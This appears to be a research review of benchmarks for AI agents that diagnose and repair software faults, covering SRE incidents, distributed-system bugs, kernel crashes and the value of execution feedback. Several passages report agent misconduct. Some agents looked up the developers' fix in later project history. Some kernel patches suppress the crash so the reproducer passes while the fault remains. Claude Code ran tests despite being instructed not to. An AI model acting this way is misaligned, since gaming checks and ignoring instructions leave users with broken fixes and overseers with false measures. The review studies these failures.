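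The time limit explains part of the low repair rate. Among successful repairs, each method's median time was between 7 and 13 minutes, about as long as the faults lasted. In one run, Claude Code identified the faulty program, which had a wrong version label and could be fixed by rolling back to the previous version. It first tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the benchmark's safety rules rejected. It got to the rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the rollback to take effect. Real faults don't disappear on a schedule, so an agent that needs 15 minutes may still be useful to an administrator.

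Slowness is only part of the explanation. With Kimi K2.5, the simple ReAct agent aimed 44 of its 46 actions at a program with an active fault, but it applied the wrong remedy and never repaired the fault.

The same agent repaired a much larger share of faults in shorter runs with fewer faults. With five faults that remained until the end of the run, it repaired half of them. With ten, it repaired 18%, and in the full test 0.6%. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, including the time available for each fault, so they don't show how much the number of faults mattered by itself. But they suggest that the test conditions explain much of the contrast with SREGym, where Stratus, using the same model, restored the service in 40.4% of runs.

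These results are a poor guide to what the best agents could do. Tian and colleagues chose the models for their price and disabled the shell in Codex and Claude Code, so these agents had to use 19 prepared tools instead. Small differences in score also mean little, because ReAct's score on one application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 depending on which faults the random schedule selected. The measure of harm to customers is noisy too. The ORBIT agent changed nothing in the system, yet customers experienced 7% less disruption when it ran with Kimi K2.5 than in a comparison run with no agent.

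### Finding the lines that caused a failure

An administrator can often return to an older version without understanding the mistake in the new one, but a developer has to find the faulty lines to correct them. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and coordinate over a network. The agent receives a user's bug report, any attached logs and the source code from before the fix. It has a shell, but its instructions discourage long tests and network services, so it normally can't reproduce the failure. It has to name the blocks of code that caused the bug, typically about four lines each, and doesn't write a patch. To establish the right answers, three people independently marked the blocks for each bug and then settled their differences.

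GPT-6 Astra found 72.6% of the marked blocks and Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both ran in mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about 100 lines mentioned earlier. They reached the right file about 85% of the time, but fewer than half of the blocks they named were correct.

Agents do worse when they have to work out where to look than when they can follow the user's description. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function, but only 65.6% when it named none of the code responsible.

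In early trials, some agents took a shortcut by searching the project's later history for the fix. Jiang and colleagues removed that history and searched the transcripts for each bug's original number. The number appeared in 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts before the change and in 4 afterwards. They discarded and repeated these attempts.

#### One fault from symptom to cause

A bug in ZooKeeper shows what the agent has to work out. ZooKeeper keeps important records identical on a group of servers. One server acts as leader, and a majority must agree on who that is. Each server holds the records in memory and also writes changes to a log on its disk. The bug unfolded in five steps:

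1. Servers A, B and C hold the same records. C is the leader and writes a new change, T1, to its log, but T1 hasn't reached the copy in its memory.
2. A and B restart before they receive T1 and form a new majority without it.
3. C stops acting as leader and rejoins them. It keeps its old copy in memory, because the developers had earlier made this change to shorten interruptions. The copy lacks T1, so C appears to match the others and nothing corrects its log.
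4. C later restarts and rebuilds its records from the log, which still contains T1.
5. C now holds a record that A and B don't have.

The cause is in the function `shutdown`, which lets C keep its old copy when C stops serving. This function is separate from the election and synchronization code, which is an obvious place to look because much of the bug report is about the choice of a leader.

Jiang and colleagues compare two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex in the same harness. In one, the agent searched for terms related to the database and synchronization, read the code that loads records and brings servers into agreement, and gave a coherent but wrong explanation that blamed the synchronization. In the other, it began with similar searches but also looked for "clear" and "shutdown". Those two searches led it to the `shutdown` function, where it found why C had kept its old copy.

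Neither attempt ran ZooKeeper. With three running servers, the agent could have compared C's memory with its log after the third step and seen T1 in only one of them. A developer could hide the symptom by adding a check to the synchronization code, but C's memory and log would still differ when it rejoined.

#### Tunnel vision and inconsistent results

Jiang and colleagues call the first attempt's mistake "tunnel vision", meaning that the agent settles on a plausible explanation early and keeps gathering evidence for it. Only 26 of the 124 runs with readable transcripts ended with an answer entirely outside the first two source files the agent opened, and only 9 of the 80 successful runs did.

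This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that opens the right file at once has no reason to leave it. In the same data, 9 of the 26 runs that moved elsewhere succeeded (35%), compared with 71 of the other 98 (72%). Harder bugs probably account for much of that difference, since agents are more likely to start in the wrong file when the bug is hard. Tunnel vision does occur in the transcripts, but the count doesn't establish that agents would do better if they changed direction more often.

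The agents also fail by being inconsistent. Each agent tried every bug three times, and the share of correct blocks varied between attempts by more than 20 percentage points on 14 of the 120 bugs for GPT-6 Astra, on 19 for Claude Opus 5.5 and on as many as 36 for some other models. Small choices early in a run can cause this variation. On another ZooKeeper bug, the model Hunyuan3 searched the same log in two attempts. In one, it looked for messages about elections and made the wrong diagnosis, while in the other it looked for errors and found the faulty code.

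Inconsistency explains only some of the answers that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 missed, because each model missed most of its missing answers in all three attempts. Always picking the best of the three attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's result from 72.6% to 76.5% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.8% to 78.4%.

A small trial suggests that a poor diagnosis can also make a repair less likely. Jiang and colleagues tested a repair agent on six bugs, with 18 attempts under each condition. The agent edited the faulty block in 9 attempts with a good diagnosis, 2 with no diagnosis, and 0 with a poor one. The researchers recorded where the agent made its changes but didn't establish how many patches worked.

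### Repairing kernel crashes

Crashes of the Linux kernel allow a direct test that the ZooKeeper agents lacked. Syzkaller, a program that sends the kernel unusual sequences of requests until something breaks, has found thousands of them. It records each crash in a report and supplies a reproducer, a small program that triggers the crash again. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, used 534 of these bugs from April 2024 to December 2025. Their procedure works as follows:

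1. The benchmark fetches the faulty version of the kernel's source code and compiles it with the original settings.
2. It starts this kernel in a virtual machine and runs the reproducer. Many crashes depend on chance timing, so it tries up to five times and keeps only bugs that it can reproduce.
3. The agent works in a container that holds the source code and the crash report. It looks for the cause and edits the code.
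4. The agent runs a command that sends its edits to other computers, which rebuild the kernel, start it and run the reproducer again.
5. The agent learns that the crash is gone, that a crash still occurs (with a new stack trace), or that the code doesn't compile. It can then revise its patch.
6. When the agent has finished, the benchmark runs the reproducer 25 times on the patched kernel. The patch passes if the kernel never crashes.

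The 25 runs are necessary because a faulty kernel can complete a few without crashing by chance. An unrepaired kernel that crashes in one run out of ten has about a 7% chance of completing all 25 (0.9²⁵). If it crashes in one run out of five, the chance is about 0.4%.

The agent has no shell on the kernel that crashes. It can test a patch, but it doesn't get the kind of debugging output that Torvalds's AI analyzed for his graphics fault. Each test of a patch that compiles takes about 20 minutes, and agents with Gemini 3 Pro averaged fewer than two tests per attempt.

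Repair rates have risen quickly from almost nothing. In *KGym* (2024), the best model stopped 0.72% of crashes by itself and 5.38% with help in finding the relevant code. In *kAgent*, Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the process more like a developer's. Their agent, which appears to be a later version of CrashFixer, writes several hypotheses about the cause and ranks them against a record of the functions that ran before the crash. It then writes patches for the best hypotheses, discards any that don't compile and tests the most promising one. It stopped 54.5% of crashes, or about 65% when given the files to change.

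Huang and colleagues found that mini-SWE-agent, a general agent, could match the specialized CrashFixer on the newer bugs. When both used Gemini 3 Pro and were given the names of the right files, mini-SWE-agent stopped 69.4% of crashes and CrashFixer stopped 68.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result under a spending limit, stopping 74.2% of crashes without being given the file names. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

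#### Stopping the crash without removing the cause

Only 19.9% of Claude Opus 4.5's patches both stopped the crash and matched the developers' fixes in structure and logic. Other patches may also be valid, because a bug often has several possible fixes. Huang and colleagues therefore place the true success rate between 19.9% and 74.2%. The lower figure is approximate because it relies on a language model's classifications, which agreed with human judgments about 90% of the time in a check on older patches.

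Some patches suppress the symptom without fixing the fault. Suppose the kernel crashes when a program asks for the status of an unplugged device, because the kernel has already released the memory that held it. A proper repair would keep that memory until nothing needs it. An agent could instead make the status function return before it reads anything. The reproducer would run 25 times without a crash, but the function would no longer report the status of any device. Huang and colleagues found patches that bypass faulty code in this way, and others that replace a bad value with an acceptable one when they should report an error.

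Giving the agent access to test results doesn't prevent this, because the reproducer checks only for a crash. Access greatly increased the share of crashes that agents stopped, but hardly changed the share of patches that matched the developers'. When mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro was told which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4% compared with 75.0%), but more of its patches matched (17.2% compared with 15.3%). Huang and colleagues attribute this to less suppression. The differences are small, but they fit the idea that a better diagnosis can lower a pass rate that counts only crashes.

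## What access to the machine and its feedback contribute

The kernel-crash results suggest that the value of access depends partly on what the verifier checks. It also depends on the model's prior knowledge and how much computation the model may use, so a fair test has to vary access while holding all three constant.

### Four levels of access

The table describes four levels of access and applies them to the invented photo gallery that stopped working after an update.

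| Condition | What the agent gets | In the gallery example |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | The user's account of the problem | "It no longer starts since the update" |
| Fixed description | Also some records that a person selected in advance | The service's log and settings |
| Look only | Permission to run commands and read the output, but not to change anything | The agent can try to read the database from the service's account |
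| Change and test | Permission to alter the system and test it again | The agent can add the override, restart the service and load the photographs |

An agent that can't change the system submits its repair as a script, and the verifier runs the script on a fresh copy. The contribution of interaction is the difference in pass rate between agents that can change and test the system and agents that can't, with the same model, problems and budget. If an agent repairs 40 of 100 services from a fixed description and 65 when it can change and test them, interaction contributed 25 percentage points. Interaction may contribute nothing to a particular repair, as when an agent guesses the gallery's new setting.

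The result also depends on who wrote the description. Someone who already suspects the cause will include the right log, and so will have done part of the exploration before the agent starts.

### Comparing the loop with repeated attempts

An agent in a loop uses more computation than a model that answers once, and the extra computation might have helped even without access to the machine. A fair comparison therefore gives the same amount of computation to a model that makes repeated independent attempts, each without information from earlier failures.

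Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems with a single answer to each, and 60% with a loop that uses five times as much compute. If every attempt at every problem had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would include a correct answer for 83% of the problems (1 − 0.7⁵), more than the loop solves. If the model always solved the same 30% and never the others, five attempts would still solve only 30%. Real sets of problems fall between these extremes.

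Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, cites research by Brown and colleagues in which more attempts produced at least one correct answer for more problems, and notes that this helps only if one can identify the correct answer. This matters when comparing an agent that learns from the machine's feedback with a model that makes repeated attempts without it. If the model must choose among its answers without the machine, the comparison measures everything that access contributes. If a test on the machine chooses, the comparison measures only what the agent gained by learning from its failures.

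A good way to check whether agents mostly recall known fixes is to have an agent propose five fixes from memory, test each on a fresh copy of the system, and keep one that passes. If this works as well as letting the agent revise its fix in a loop using the machine's output, the agent is mostly recalling fixes for those problems. If the loop works better, the agent must have learned something from the output that led it to a fix it would not otherwise have proposed. None of the experiments described below made this comparison, so their gains may partly reflect extra computation.

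### Why feedback matters more in long tasks

Small errors accumulate in a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. Without feedback, the agent succeeds in about 37% of attempts:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose the agent notices nine errors in ten from the machine's output and repairs them. An error then remains in only one step out of 1,000, and the agent succeeds in about 90% of attempts:

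0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The agent makes as many errors as before, but it succeeds more than twice as often. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, that any unrepaired error makes the attempt fail, and that repairs never cause new errors.

Errors often come in clusters, such as when an agent misunderstands the system at the start. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, and the tenth has errors in 10% of its steps. Average reliability per step is still 99%, but 90% of runs now succeed without any feedback. Using feedback to repair nine errors in ten raises the success rate only to about 94%.

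An agent can also mistake a normal result for a failure and break something that worked. If it does this at one correct step in 200, the success rate with feedback falls from 90% to about 55%. Many errors are harmless, though. A mistyped command usually returns an error message and changes nothing, so the 37% may be too low. The calculation shows why feedback can matter a great deal, but it can't predict a particular agent's pass rate.

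### Three early experiments

#### Databases with unknown tables

Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, asked models 1,034 questions about the contents of 20 databases, which the models had to answer by writing queries in SQL, the usual language for databases. They compared giving a model a single attempt with giving it up to ten turns and showing it what the database returned each time. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the questions correctly with a single attempt and 73.7% with up to ten turns.

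This large gain came mostly because the models started without information they needed. They did not know the names of the tables, so they made them up. When GPT-3.5 had to count the countries in each continent, it queried a table named `continent` and got an error. It then listed the tables and found one named `continents`. The researchers therefore ran some of the models again with a description of the relevant database in the prompt. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

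| GPT-3.5 Turbo | One attempt | Up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 10.5% | 47.3% |
| Description of the database | 67.9% | 72.8% |

Interaction added 36.8 points when the model didn't have the description and 4.9 points when it did. Most of what the model learned by exploring was information it could have received at the start. Exploring was also an unreliable way to get that information, since the model did better with the description and one attempt than with ten turns and no description.

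Even the 4.9 points may overstate the benefit of feedback. The loop stopped as soon as the scoring program accepted an answer, so the model had up to ten guesses instead of one. Ten independent guesses, scored in the same way, might have closed some of the gap.

#### A shell and a simpler interface

Some of the same researchers then studied software repair. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) used 300 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the source code, and hidden tests check its repair.

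GPT-4 Turbo repaired 2.7% of the bugs when it had to write a patch immediately from files a keyword search had selected. With a plain Linux shell, it repaired 11%. With SWE-agent's interface, a small set of commands designed for language models, it repaired 18%.

Access to the machine accounts for only part of the improvement from 2.7% to 11%. The shell agent's prompt included an example of a successful repair, and without the example it repaired only 7.3% of the bugs. Successful runs with the shell also cost about 11 times as much as those without it. If all the bugs had been equally hard, 11 independent attempts at each bug without the shell would have correctly patched about 26% of them. The true figure would probably have been much lower, because many of the bugs were too hard for the model however often it tried.

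The further rise to 18% came from a better way of giving commands and receiving results. SWE-agent's editing command showed the changed lines and rejected edits that contained syntax errors. Without the syntax check, the agent repaired 15% of the bugs. But the agent repaired fewer bugs with a search tool that displayed one match at a time (12%) than with no special search tool (15.7%). With the tool, it tended to go through every match until it ran out of money or room in its context window.

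The agent's edits are also evidence that errors are not independent. When the agent attempted an edit, it eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failed attempt. Difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time, so the edits it had to retry were harder on average.

#### A look inside the running program

In *debug-gym*, Yuan, Moss and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a more specific kind of access by giving some agents a debugger, which pauses a program and shows the values it is working with. All the agents could edit the code, run the tests and read the error messages, within a limit of 50 steps and ten edits. The table gives their success rates on SWE-bench Lite, the same set of bugs apart from two.

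| Model | No debugger | Debugger from the start | Debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The debugger clearly helped the stronger models, but GPT-4o did slightly worse when it had the debugger from the start. On short programming exercises, the debugger made no clear difference for any model.

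In one task, the code added up the prices in a shopping cart. The test required a total of 10.23, but the exact sum was 10.225 and Python rounded it down. The error message alone didn't show which part of the calculation was wrong. GPT-4o corrected how the program applied discounts but never passed the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the debugger to evaluate the rounding separately, saw that it didn't give 10.23, and changed the rounding method.

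Having a debugger may have helped partly by prompting the models to investigate before editing. Without it, most of them edited the code repeatedly and seldom opened other files. Every model in these three experiments is now obsolete, so gains of the same size are unlikely today.

### What running code adds for newer models

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with newer models in *To Run or Not to Run* and found almost no benefit from running code. They had agents work on 200 bugs from SWE-bench, with and without an instruction not to run the project's code or tests. Agents given the instruction could still read and search all the files.

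Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 63.5% of the bugs without running code and 65.5% when it could run code without limit. Codex with GPT-5.2 repaired 73.5% and 74%. The average gain was 1.25 points, which could easily be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a true gain of about four points. Running code more than doubled the tokens Claude Code used and roughly doubled its time, so the gain might have disappeared if tokens and time had been held equal.

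Claude Code sometimes ran tests despite being instructed not to, so the researchers repeated half of its restricted runs with the test commands blocked. It repaired 63% of these bugs, compared with 67% in the unrestricted runs.

The agents had little need to run the code because they could usually find the fault by reading. Among the bugs that an agent repaired whether or not it could run code, it edited a correct file more than 95% of the time even when it couldn't. When Claude Code did run code before its first edit for these bugs, only about half of the runs returned anything that helped locate the fault. For bugs of this kind, the bug report and the source code together describe the problem very well.

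Memorization is another possible explanation, since the bugs and their fixes are public. Lin and colleagues compared the patches each agent wrote under the two conditions and found them identical for 24% of the bugs with Claude Code and 1% with Codex, so the agents were not simply reproducing a memorized patch. They could still have remembered where a fault was and written new code to fix it.

*Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) reports a larger effect for a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Without execution feedback, the model's score on Terminal-Bench fell from about 52% to 43.6%, and its score on a code-restructuring test fell from 31.0 to 21.5. But the harness divides the code among components that each edit their own part, so it must trace every failure to the component responsible. An ordinary agent doesn't have to do this, so its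 scores might fall less without feedback.

The tasks may also explain some of the difference. In SWE-bench, the agent has to change source code that it can read in full, whereas many Terminal-Bench tasks require it to produce a working system. Access should matter most when the machine contains facts that aren't in any available text, as with the Surface table's camera card. The small gain that Lin and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to how much access helps with undocumented hardware.

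A written guide to a project adds little when the agent can explore the project itself. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) describes 288 runs in which two agents worked on 17 tasks from real projects, with and without such a guide. The guide made no measurable difference to correctness, although the study was too small to rule out effects of up to 10 or 15 points. Most failures happened because the agents couldn't write a correct solution, and more information about the project would not have helped.

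An agent's exact tools also seem to matter less than they did in 2024. Yang (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, gave Claude Code and Codex their full set of tools, only a shell, or only a tool that executes code. The differences in pass rate were too small to distinguish from chance, but costs varied.

### The same access with a different instruction

The harness can still affect how well an agent uses its access. Rodionov ran a Codex-based agent with two versions of one instruction. One told it to keep working until the task was complete. The other told it to stop and report whenever it met a problem or was unsure. A short script answered each report with a reminder to continue toward the goal and a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary. The script gave no advice about the problem, so it was close to an automated version of Torvalds telling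 his AI to keep going.

Rodionov used Terminal-Bench 2.1 and two sets of games, ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze. In ARC-AGI-3, the player must discover each game's rules by acting, and the score depends on the levels completed and the number of actions. AGI Maze consists of labyrinths. The table shows results for the weakest and strongest of the four configurations.

| Model and reasoning setting | Test | Keep working | Stop and report |
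|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | ARC-AGI-3 | 27.6% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5, high | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | ARC-AGI-3 | 89.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 86.9% | 85.4% |

The new instruction raised the average score in all four configurations on ARC-AGI-3 and in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze. On Terminal-Bench, scores changed little, with some rising and others falling. Rodionov did not equalize computation, and the agent that stopped to report used 2% to 52% more of it on ARC-AGI-3. The improvement may therefore have come from the chance to reconsider, the extra computation, or both.

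These results give only limited support to the idea that a script can replace a persistent person. The reminders had no consistent effect on practical terminal tasks. But the agents already solved about 80% or more of those tasks, and every task had a time limit, so persistence could not have helped much.

In another version, a script restarted each lost ARC-AGI-3 game, and the agent was no longer supposed to do so itself. The agent already knew the rule for restarting, so the script gave it no new information. But the score rose from 34.9% to 45.9% with GPT-5.5 at the high setting, at about three times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, it rose from 91.0% to 93.3% at almost the same cost. Evidently, an agent can have the information it needs and still use it badly. The stronger model had less to gain from help.

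More experience did not always help. Practice on seven easier labyrinths with visible maps lowered GPT-5.5's average scores on the labyrinth that followed. The same practice generally helped GPT-5.6 Sol, except for a slight drop at the maximum setting.

### A laptop that watched its own screen

An agent can't check a result it has no way of observing, however good its instructions are. A graphics driver, for example, can compile and load without an error while the screen shows a distorted picture. TechRadar's *AI on Intel MacBook laptop uses webcam and mirror* describes how Justin Schroeder, a Linux developer, gave an agent a way to see the screen. He was working on support for AMD's Radeon graphics in Omarchy, a version of Linux, on an older MacBook.

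A laptop's camera faces the user, so Schroeder placed a mirror in front of it to reflect the screen. The agent could then work through the whole loop on the physical machine:

1. It changed the driver's code and rebuilt the driver.
2. It ran the new driver, which changed the picture on the screen.
3. It examined the reflection through the camera for faults such as flickering, distortion or the wrong resolution.
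4. It used what it found to decide on the next change.

An ordinary screenshot might have missed some of these faults, because the computer usually makes a screenshot from the image in memory, before the graphics hardware sends the picture to the screen. The screenshot can therefore look perfect while the screen is black.

The demonstration shows that a cheap addition can replace a person checking the screen after every change. It doesn't show how much the mirror contributed, because there was no comparison with the same agent working without it. It also doesn't show that the method is reliable, or that an agent can produce a complete driver without help. Many of a driver's functions never appear on the screen. For example, a camera pointed at Torvalds's computer would have shown the black screen but not the damaged page table that caused it.

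Schroeder also had to realize that the agent needed to see the screen, and then find a way to show it. Schaller made a similar human contribution when he pointed a camera at his scanner's lamp. An agent might have suggested Schroeder's solution, but someone would still have had to position the mirror.

The mirror can also cause an error because it reverses left and right. If a driver flipped the picture, as Claude's first driver for the Surface table did, an agent that forgot about the reflection could think the picture was correct.

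### When feedback misleads

#### Delayed effects

An agent may check a result before the effect of its command appears. In the version of Terminal-Bench that Rodionov used, the agent could type a command and read the screen, but the interface didn't wait for the command to finish. An unchanged screen could mean that the command had failed, had finished without printing anything, or was still running. An agent that guessed wrong might start a second installation and damage files that the first was still writing.

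Longer delays are harder to handle. Any change that includes a restart will appear to fix the shop's leaking payment program for a few hours. The agent can avoid being misled by measuring memory use. If it still rises with every sale, the fault is still there, and the agent can find this out within minutes instead of waiting for the next crash.

#### Intermittent faults

An agent that makes far fewer test runs than the kernel benchmark's 25 can easily mistake a useless change for a repair. If a program crashes in one run out of five, three runs after a useless change will all succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). An agent that tests ten useless changes three times each can expect about five of them to look like repairs. To keep the chance of this mistake below 5% for each change, it needs 14 successful runs in a row.

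Fixes for rare faults, such as the laptop's wireless dropouts, take too long to test. If dropouts come at random, once every three days on average, there is still about a 10% chance of a week without one after a change that does nothing. For nine days, the chance is about 5%. An agent working overnight can't collect that evidence, however many commands it runs, unless it first finds a way to make the fault happen more often, for instance by putting the connection under a heavy load.

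#### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

An agent that writes its own tests can repeat its misunderstanding in them. Suppose a bug report says a program misreads "03/04", and the agent wrongly assumes the month should come first. It changes the program to read the date as March 4 and writes a test that checks for March 4. The test passes, but the user meant April 3.

Lin and colleagues found that this kind of false reassurance is common. They looked at bugs that an agent failed to repair both with and without permission to run code. When the agents could run code and tested their patches, the tests passed at least once for 81% of these bugs with Claude Code and all of them with Codex, but the hidden tests rejected the final patches.

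Passing an agent's own tests can make a patch only slightly more likely to be correct, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose 70% of the agent's patches are correct, and its tests accept all of those along with 80% of the incorrect ones. Out of 100 patches, 70 correct and 24 incorrect ones pass. A patch that passes is therefore correct about 74% of the time, compared with 70% before testing.

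Running a new test on the unrepaired program is a useful precaution, because a test that passes there can't be detecting the fault. But the test for March 4 would fail before the change and pass afterward, just as a good test would. To catch a misreading of the report, the agent needs independent evidence, such as an older version of the program that handled the date correctly or an answer from the user.

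## Whether agents apply what they know or repeat what they remember

Running code barely helped agents repair the SWE-bench bugs, so most of what they needed was already in the files or in the model. People who hold the recall view expect running code to contribute little to agents' successes in general, because they think the agent usually has the fix in memory before it issues a command.

### The recall view at its strongest

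Language models learn from far more manuals, source code, mailing lists and repair threads than any administrator could read. An agent's apparent discovery may therefore be a fix that somebody posted years ago. A web search can miss such a post, because the page may have disappeared or may describe the fault in different words.

An agent may also remember a type of bug or a method, not just a specific fix. The QEMU fault that slowed Axboe's disk was new, but it was a lost wakeup, an old kind of mistake in which a program fails to wake a sleeping thread. A model that has read about many lost wakeups could suspect one here without having seen this case. The advice to record a scanner's messages under Windows was on the SANE mailing list long before Schaller's agent followed it, and Mehta's first printer driver used an idea that was already public.

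Word-for-word copying explains less of the agents' success. In TerminalWorld, successful agents' commands overlapped only 21.4% with those in the human recordings, though the agents could still have remembered a different published solution.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the games that Rodionov used, describes how a model can even learn a whole type of problem without seeing the test. The model invents tasks similar to the known ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct solutions. After millions of such tasks, the model has practiced something similar to almost any new test.

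The foundation believes this happened, by accident or design, to its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of puzzles on colored grids. It cites Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle. The prompt gave the colors as numbers and did not mention the benchmark or which color each number stood for, yet the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the benchmark's color code. This is good evidence that the model's training data included information about the benchmark, but not that it included the answer to that puzzle.

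Terminal work suits this kind of training because there is plenty of text about it and a program can check whether a repair worked. A developer could break thousands of containers automatically and train a model on the successful repairs. When an agent trained this way investigates an unfamiliar fault, it may be repeating a search it has practiced many times.

The view that agents only repeat what they remember can be stretched to explain any success, just as one could say that an experienced administrator only repeats what 20 years of work have taught. The view is useful only if it also predicts failures. It should predict that agents do badly when the usual approach doesn't fit and the only evidence of that is on the machine. The Surface table is a counterexample, because no manual described the layout of the camera card's data and Claude worked it out from the old driver and the hardware.

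### Calculating the right choice and making another

Another criticism is that models have the right knowledge but don't act on it, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. The same agent can have this problem and also rely on recall. In SREGym, about a fifth of Claude Code's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis, as one would expect from an agent that applies standard remedies. About a sixth of its correct diagnoses led to no successful repair.

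Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a simple game. The player faces several buttons that pay random rewards, with a different average for each button, and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. A player who sticks with the best button so far may miss a better one. A standard strategy, UCB (upper confidence bound), therefore gives each button a score that rewards trying what is little known. One common version is

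average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose that after ten presses, red has paid 0.5 on average over six presses and blue has paid 0.3 on its only press. Red scores about 1.4 and blue about 2.4, so the player should press blue. A button that the player has never pressed comes before both.

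The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculation identified the right button in 87% of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and it pressed the best-scoring button it had already tried 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction). Overall, the model calculated correctly and followed the calculation in about 18% of its moves.

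This is specifically a failure of exploration, because the model tended to return to a familiar button even after calculating that it should try a new one. In games with ten buttons, the larger models tried an average of about 6.5 and seldom tried a new one after the first ten presses. Gemma2 27B did almost as well as UCB when the researchers had it try every button at the start, so it could use the information but didn't gather it on its own. Rodionov's scripted restarts helped in a similar way, because a program carried out a rule that the agent already knew.

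Training also reduced the problem. Models explored more after Schmied and colleagues trained them on the rewards they earned. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons they tried from 50% to 70%. The gap is therefore partly a habit that developers can change. Gemma2 dates from 2024, and the researchers didn't test any leading models.

#### Later tests of the gap

*PaperGuide* (2026) repeats a version of the test with three buttons. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct calculated correctly in only 13.7% of steps and pressed the right button in 41.6% of those. A version trained to read research papers more efficiently reached 16.5% and 50.3%. Pressing at random would be right a third of the time, so the original model gained little from its correct calculations, but its main problem was that it seldom calculated correctly. Results for such a small model are weak evidence of how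 GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform.

Longer tasks make the gap harder to measure. An agent that runs a shop may lose money because it didn't notice a shift in demand, or because it noticed but placed the wrong order. Comparing it with a program that is given the true demand can't separate these causes, and it penalizes the agent for lacking information it never received. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, with a program that receives only the same symptoms as the agent and draws the best inference from them. An agent that ignores the symptoms scores 0, and one that matches the program scores 1. The method also records how long the agent takes to recognize a change and how often it acts on a correct diagnosis. The same comparison would suit faults in running services, where benchmarks usually report only whether the agent succeeded.

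An agent with a shell has a partial remedy that Gemma2 lacked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can write its procedure as a program and have the computer run it. In the button game, a few lines of code could calculate the scores and press the right button every time. On an administrator's computer, a script could make a backup, check that it opens, and start the upgrade only if it does, so the agent can't skip a precaution it has just described. But a script can enforce a step only if the agent or somebody else has foreseen it.

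### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model can also explain a concept correctly without being able to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognize examples of the concept, produce examples under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit.

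| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure score | Actual share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize an example | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first score looks worse than it is because the researchers doubled the error rate for recognition. Guessing would be right half the time on that task, so doubling makes a score of 1 equal to guessing. The models varied a good deal, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing to produce a valid example 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

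In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognized the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a person would hardly ever give this combination of answers. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a good exam can catch those misunderstandings by asking for a definition and a few examples. If models misunderstand in other ways, passing the exam is much weaker evidence of what they can do.

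These results also fit the recall view. The models did very well at defining rhyme schemes and game-theory terms, but they could have remembered those definitions, which are common in training text. They did less well when they had to apply the definitions to something new. Some of the poems in the recognition test, for example, came from competitions held after the models' training had ended.

The study's main weakness is that no group of people took the same tests. The study includes mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but some of the other questions are hard. For example, someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still disagree with an expert about whether a Reddit post commits it.

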